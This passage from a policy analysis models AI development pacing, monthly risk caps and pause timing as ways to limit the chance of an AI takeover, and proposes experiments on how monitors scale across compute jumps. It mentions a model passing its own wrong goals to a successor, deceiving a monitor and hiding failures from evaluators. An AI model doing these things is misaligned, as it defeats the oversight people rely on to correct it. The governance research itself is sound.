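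The 1 percent figure comes from the group's judgments. The group supposes that the period that Gan models would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that capping risk could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, a 40 percent risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

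The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly risk cap also shares a weakness with a ratio cap, because it limits the risk in each month but not the number of months. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A limit on total risk would prevent this accumulation, but assessors would have to estimate how much of the limit each company had already used.

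A risk cap has the advantage of rewarding companies for whatever makes them safer. A company could switch to training methods that were a tenth as efficient but easier to control, or pay for better monitoring. If it caught a model trying to pass its own wrong goals to its successor, withdrawing the model would help more than slowing down would. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, giving researchers more time with capable AI.

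The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses:

- The rule needs competent assessors whose numbers are accurate, and companies will press them to find little risk.
- A hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computation are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company.
- Estimates of near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research.
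- They may also miss dangers outside the company. A lab that advances because its own model seems safe gives competitors a stronger model to steal or imitate.
- A badly run system could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

These are serious problems. Effective compute is difficult to measure, and a regulator couldn't check an estimate of existential risk against a record of past catastrophes. Measurement for a risk limit may therefore depend on which experts the regulator trusts.

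### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government may also have to promise that safety measures won't delay its companies too long, because a rival could overtake them. Gan asks whether a lab could stay under a monthly risk ceiling and still reach every level of capability no more than a year late. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month in total, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

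The lab could keep both promises under one plan if safety research were productive enough. For the first year, it puts all its computation into safety research and doesn't advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computation instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until development ends at month 30.

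This plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. They receive nothing for the first two and a half years, but in the model, AI services become so much more valuable over time that most of the five-year value comes later.

The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in Gan's main scenario, which is the lowest productivity at which the plan works. At the main scenario's productivity, the plan leaves a risk of 2 percent. Customers lose less, only 4.1 percent, under a plan with 7.5 months of preparation, which leaves a risk of 8 percent. Below 57 percent productivity, no plan could keep both promises. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan doesn't know whether one exists that could.

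Most of the important inputs are judgments. The 18-month schedule, the 75 and 40 percent risks and the one-year lead come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that the danger at full speed is half state hazard and half step hazard, and that three quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range.

Some results change little under other assumptions. When Gan doubles the full-speed schedule to 36 months, the productivity the plan needs falls from 69 to 59 percent of the fitted value, and the minimum for any plan falls from 57 to 50 percent. Starting with a 25, 10 or 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent doesn't change these thresholds, partly because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk. If the ceiling stayed the same, a lower starting risk would make it easier to meet.

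The loss to customers is much less certain. It rises from 13 to 43 percent with the 36-month schedule, because they go without service until month 48 of the 60. The plan also depends heavily on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than in the main scenario.

Under a ceiling, the length of the delay is uncertain because it depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Gan also simulates a simpler rule under which the lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling. This rule delays development by a year in the main scenario, but by 25 months if safety research is half as productive and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Limits on computation, by contrast, fix the dates but leave the risk unknown. In Gan's two-country model, a ceiling in the leading country alone raises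 global risk if the rival country keeps racing, as the lag on research models did.

### When a month of delay is worth most

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, once AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Going too fast is more dangerous then, and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. This is one reason it prefers a risk cap over holding capability research to a fixed share of computation, which would add most of the extra time at lower levels of capability.

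Gan's scenario gives some support to this view. At full speed, the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in that period. But that doesn't make it the best time to pause. If the lab later resumes the same path, a month's pause reduces total hazard by approximately

knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

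At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Almost all the danger is still ahead, and the lab can wait fairly safely with its current model. The value falls over time and becomes negative at month 15.9, after which another month with the current model adds more danger than the new knowledge removes.

In Gan's model, a lab that pauses for a year at the start and moves its computing power from capability research to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. If productivity triples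 but no knowledge fades, pausing at the start is still best.

Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss an extension of their speed-limit model in which harms can become harder to fix as a technology grows. That would be another reason to wait early on.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "early" in Gan's scenario means when AI has fully automated coding, and the AI Futures Project is also confident that aggressive pacing should begin around then. Its members disagree about whether to begin sooner. A lab could pause at that point to build up protection and slow down again near the end. Gan's calculation counts against waiting until the end to start.

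### Measuring how danger grows with a jump

A lab could test part of this question on small models. It could build monitors and other safeguards for one model, then apply them unchanged to models with 4, 16 and 256 times the effective compute. These jumps are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 orders of magnitude, so each is twice the one before. If the harm from failures also doubles from each jump to the next, danger is proportional to the size of the jump, and if the harm quadruples, danger grows with the square of the size.

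The lab could then compare two ways of reaching the 256-fold model. One team would build it directly, while another would take four fourfold steps and rebuild its safeguards at each. Both teams would need the same total time and number of researchers. Otherwise, the second might do better only because it did more safety work. The lab would also count failures at every step to see whether the extra models created dangers of their own.

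An experiment could separate the effect of jump size from that of speed by giving some teams a day at each step and others a month. If small steps helped only the teams with a month, a ratio cap would need a minimum interval between steps. If small steps helped both groups equally, the cap might be useful by itself.

Records from real releases would be harder to interpret. At Anthropic, for example, steps have recently become larger and progress has become faster. If safety failures became more common, nobody could tell from those records alone which change was responsible. To separate the two effects, labs would have to report the size of each step, the time since the last one and the problems that earlier tests had missed. At least some labs would also have to take large steps slowly or small steps quickly.

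Experiments like these can measure common failures, such as a monitor overlooking a deceptive answer. Applying the results to a loss of control would also require assuming that larger jumps make rare catastrophes more likely in the same way they make ordinary failures more likely. That assumption could be wrong if a stronger model learned to hide its failures from the people counting them.
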